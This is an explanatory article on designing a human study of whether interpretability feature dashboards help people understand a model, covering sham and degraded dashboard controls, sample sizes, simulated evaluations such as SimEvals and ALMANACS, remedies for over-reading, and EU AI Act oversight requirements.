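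The first group sees the real dashboards. The second sees degraded ones. For these, the team replaces 6 of the 20 excerpts with texts that don't activate the feature and rewrites the label to fit the mixture. A dashboard for the Golden Gate Bridge might then include six excerpts about ferries and have the label "Crossing San Francisco Bay". The third group sees sham dashboards, each taken from another feature chosen at random. A reviewer might have to choose between a text about a bridge and one about a museum while looking at a dashboard about spelling mistakes. The fourth group sees only the texts. They would score 50 per cent by guessing, but may do better if texts that activate features tend to stand out.

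Reviewers give their confidence in each answer, from 50 to 100 per cent. The three groups with dashboards also rate them for clarity, usefulness and completeness, first after looking through a few dashboards but before answering any questions, and again after the last question but before learning their scores. Nobody receives feedback during the test, because the sham group would learn from it that something was wrong, and because overseers seldom get any.

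### How many reviewers the team needs

Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which they calculated would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 points. The calculation is:

smallest detectable difference = 2.49 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group)

The factor 2.49 combines the 80 per cent chance of detection with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The assumed standard deviation of 17.3 points is that of scores spread evenly between 35 and 95 per cent.

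Scores varied more than that, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points for fully correct heatmaps and 17.9 at 85 per cent overlap. The comparison between those two groups therefore had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was 10 points or more. This is partly why the observed difference of 6.6 points was inconclusive. A study designed to detect a difference of that size would have needed about 125 people per group.

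The dashboard team should use a two-sided test, since a wrong dashboard could be better or worse than none, and this raises the factor to 2.80. If reviewers with real dashboards vary as much as people with fully correct heatmaps did, and reviewers with sham dashboards vary as much as people with the worst heatmaps did, 80 reviewers per group (320 in all) would be enough to detect a difference of about 8.4 points. A small pilot would give better estimates of the variation than these heatmap figures, which come from a task with wavy lines.

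The number of reviewers also limits what the ratings can show. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the average ratings of two groups of 80 reviewers is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way. Equal averages would rule out a large difference in ratings but not a small one.

### What the results would mean

The table gives five made-up sets of scores and the likeliest interpretation of each.

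| Real | Degraded | Sham | No dashboard | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 50% | 50% | Reviewers learn from the dashboard, and errors in it cost them accuracy |
| 75% | 74% | 50% | 50% | Reviewers learn from it, and these particular errors hardly matter |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | Having any dashboard helps, perhaps because people read the texts more carefully |
| 75% | 65% | 50% | 60% | A correct dashboard helps, but a wrong one is worse than none |
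| 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% | The dashboard lacks the information, or reviewers can't find it |

The first ratings should be about the same for real and sham dashboards, because a sham is a good dashboard for some other feature. Reviewers who have only looked at it cannot tell that it is attached to the wrong feature. Researchers often collect ratings this way, by showing people a display and asking what they think of it.

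By the second rating, reviewers with sham dashboards have had a chance to notice the mismatch. Someone shown a sham about spelling mistakes, for example, has seen 40 pairs of texts for 20 features, and the dashboards have seldom matched either text. If reviewers still rate the sham as highly as the real dashboard, their ratings carry no information about faithfulness. This is the most important result the study could produce, and it would hold even if reviewers scored 75 per cent with the real dashboards and the more satisfied among them scored higher. If ratings fall for the sham but not for the real dashboard, opinions become useful once people have tried a dashboard on new texts, and the team should stop collecting them before then.

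Reviewers' confidence in their answers may reveal doubts that their ratings of the display miss. Reviewers who are 80 per cent confident when using a sham display but right only half the time have been badly misled. If they are about 55 per cent confident, they have realised that the display isn't helping them, even if they still describe it as clear.

### Programs trained to take the test

A study with 320 people is expensive, so a team may want to eliminate weak displays first. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend starting with cheap tests and finishing with real users doing the real task. They also give a reason not to use opinions as the cheap test. In an experiment on matching papers with peer reviewers, most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than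 people who saw only the model's prediction.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which test a display on a simulated participant. Researchers collect the information that each human participant would see, including the explanation, and pair it with the correct answer. They train a small neural network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. If the network can't learn to answer from a display, the display probably doesn't contain the answer in a usable form.

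They compared the trained programs with people on three tasks. In the first, people predicted a model's output, and the human scores came from Hase and Bansal's participants. In the second, people saw a piece of furniture with its measurements and a model's predicted price, and judged whether making it longer would raise that price. In the third, people judged whether a model's training data contained an error that replaced some of the ages with the average age. The last two tasks had 20 people per display. SHAP displays show Shapley values, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each measurement.

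| Task | Display | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 89% | 76% |
| | None | 82% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

Wherever one display gave the programs a large advantage, it also helped people most. Small differences did not carry over to people. In the furniture task, the programs did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The programs' scores also don't predict how high people will score, since people detected the data error only about two-thirds of the time with displays that gave the programs a perfect score.

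*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compares SimEvals with a study of professional fraud analysts. The analysts did about equally well with three explanation methods, and SimEvals generally gave the same result. This agreement is limited support for SimEvals, because the analyst study had limited statistical power and both tests may have been too insensitive to detect a difference.

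Chen, Johnson and colleagues list several factors that don't affect a trained program but may affect people. A program can learn from an unfaithful display if the display varies consistently with the right answer. It could therefore learn that "silver key" means a lantern, while the same display would mislead a person. Extra detail may help a program but overwhelm people, who struggled in pilot tests of the furniture task when given three measurements instead of two. The program also doesn't receive the screen layout, so SimEvals couldn't test a dashboard whose main selling point is a better layout.

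### Language models as readers

A language model can take the test without special training. In *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 predicted how two smaller language models would answer yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. For each new question, the prompt included ten similar questions and the smaller model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and in some conditions it also included explanations. There were four kinds of explanation: a similar question that the smaller model had answered differently, the reasons that model gave for its answer, and lists of important words from two attribution methods.

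The researchers measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Predicting a 72 per cent chance of "yes" when the true figure is 90 per cent gives an error of about 0.10. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no method reliably helped.

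Mills and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on an artificial model whose rule they knew. A vague description of the rule cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation when it had one, which makes it more likely that the other explanations gave it little useful information.

Ten people then spent 40 hours each making predictions for 1,848 prompts covering five of the topics. Overall, no kind of explanation improved their predictions beyond the margin of error either. But on hiring decisions, the models' own reasons and the lists of important words did help people, while GPT-4 predicted the answers equally well with or without them. GPT-4 was better than the people at almost every combination of topic and explanation, so it often had less room to improve. Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to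 produce false negatives than false positives. A team that discards every display that fails to help a language model may therefore lose some that would help people.

The best evidence that a language model can stand in for people when testing feature dashboards comes from the odd-one-out test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two researchers largely agreed on which features were easy. The dashboard team could test such a model under the same four conditions as its reviewers. If the model did no better with real dashboards than with shams, the team should find out why before recruiting anyone. A good result would show that the dashboards contain the information, which would help interpret the last row of made-up scores, where reviewers learn nothing. Neither SimEvals nor ALMANACS can replace the human groups, and both papers say so. An AI reader's rating of a dashboard also would not show whether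 people's ratings can be trusted.

### Remedies for over-reading

Even a dashboard that passes the test may lead reviewers to conclusions it doesn't support, for example that the model relies on every active feature. Researchers have suggested several remedies but have measured the effects of only a few.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing a display with a second one that corrects what readers tend to infer wrongly from the first. In its example, a chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation could correct this by showing that the prediction would change with slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise. The counterfactual alone might suggest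 that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the chart would correct.

They suggest choosing the second display partly by its information gain:

information gain = information in the second display − information it shares with the first

Two complementary explanations should overlap a little, so that readers can connect them, but not so much that the second is redundant. The formula measures how much new information the second explanation adds, but not whether that information corrects a mistake people make. To check that, a team needs a list of common mistakes from an experiment like the one with the disease-risk displays. Complementary explanations remain a proposal, since Xuan, Sokol and colleagues leave the user studies to future work.

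A simpler remedy is to state what a display omits. A note under a feature dashboard might read, "These are the strongest examples. They don't show whether the model uses this feature." Xuan, Sokol and colleagues object that every display omits too much to list, and that a long list would overwhelm readers. This is a good argument against complete lists, but not against one or two sentences about the most common mistakes. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues plan to compare such statements with complementary explanations, but report no results for either.

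Extra wording can also mislead people. In a pilot of the furniture task, Chen, Johnson and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Many took this to mean that increasing the measurement would increase the price, which doesn't follow. The researchers noticed the mistake in participants' descriptions of their strategies and shortened the definition for the main study, but they did not measure how much the mistake affected accuracy.

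Several experiments have included practice with feedback, but few have tested its effect. In the experiment with wavy lines, participants with fully correct heatmaps were reliably above chance as a group by the seventh practice trial. None of the other three groups did so within 20 trials. In the furniture task, participants had 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five. Those with LIME averaged 67 per cent in practice and 69 per cent on the test, while those with SHAP averaged 50 per cent in practice and 41 per cent on the test. Practice apparently can't make up for a display that is wrong or doesn't contain the answer. Neither experiment had a group that practised without feedback, so neither shows how much the feedback helped. In other experiments, feedback lowered people's opinion of their own understanding and dual explanations made people more cautious, but those results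 don't show that either makes people more accurate.

The dashboard team could test a remedy by adding a fifth group that sees real dashboards with the short note. Both groups with real dashboards would answer some questions that the dashboard does not settle, so the right answer is "cannot tell". To reliably detect a rise in right answers from 25 to 40 per cent, the team would need about 150 people per group if each answered one such question, or fewer if each answered several. It would also have to check that reviewers had not started answering "cannot tell" to everything.

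### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that overseers can "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", understand the system's capacities and limitations, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The article refers to interpreting outputs, not internals, and mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account.

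Article 14 does not require a comprehension test or set a pass mark. Its most specific demand is that, with some exceptions, at least two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't specify how to measure competence. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

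Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training. Researchers could also have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure whether they notice its errors and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one may approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments provide evidence that oversight works, but they need specialists, may not apply to other settings, and may have to be repeated whenever the system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. For an explanation display, the checklist might not prompt an experiment, because a sham dashboard would meet a requirement that overseers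 have an interpretation tool just as clearly as a real one would.

They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A European standard on human oversight is in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The summary on DIN's project page lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and does not mention testing what overseers understand.
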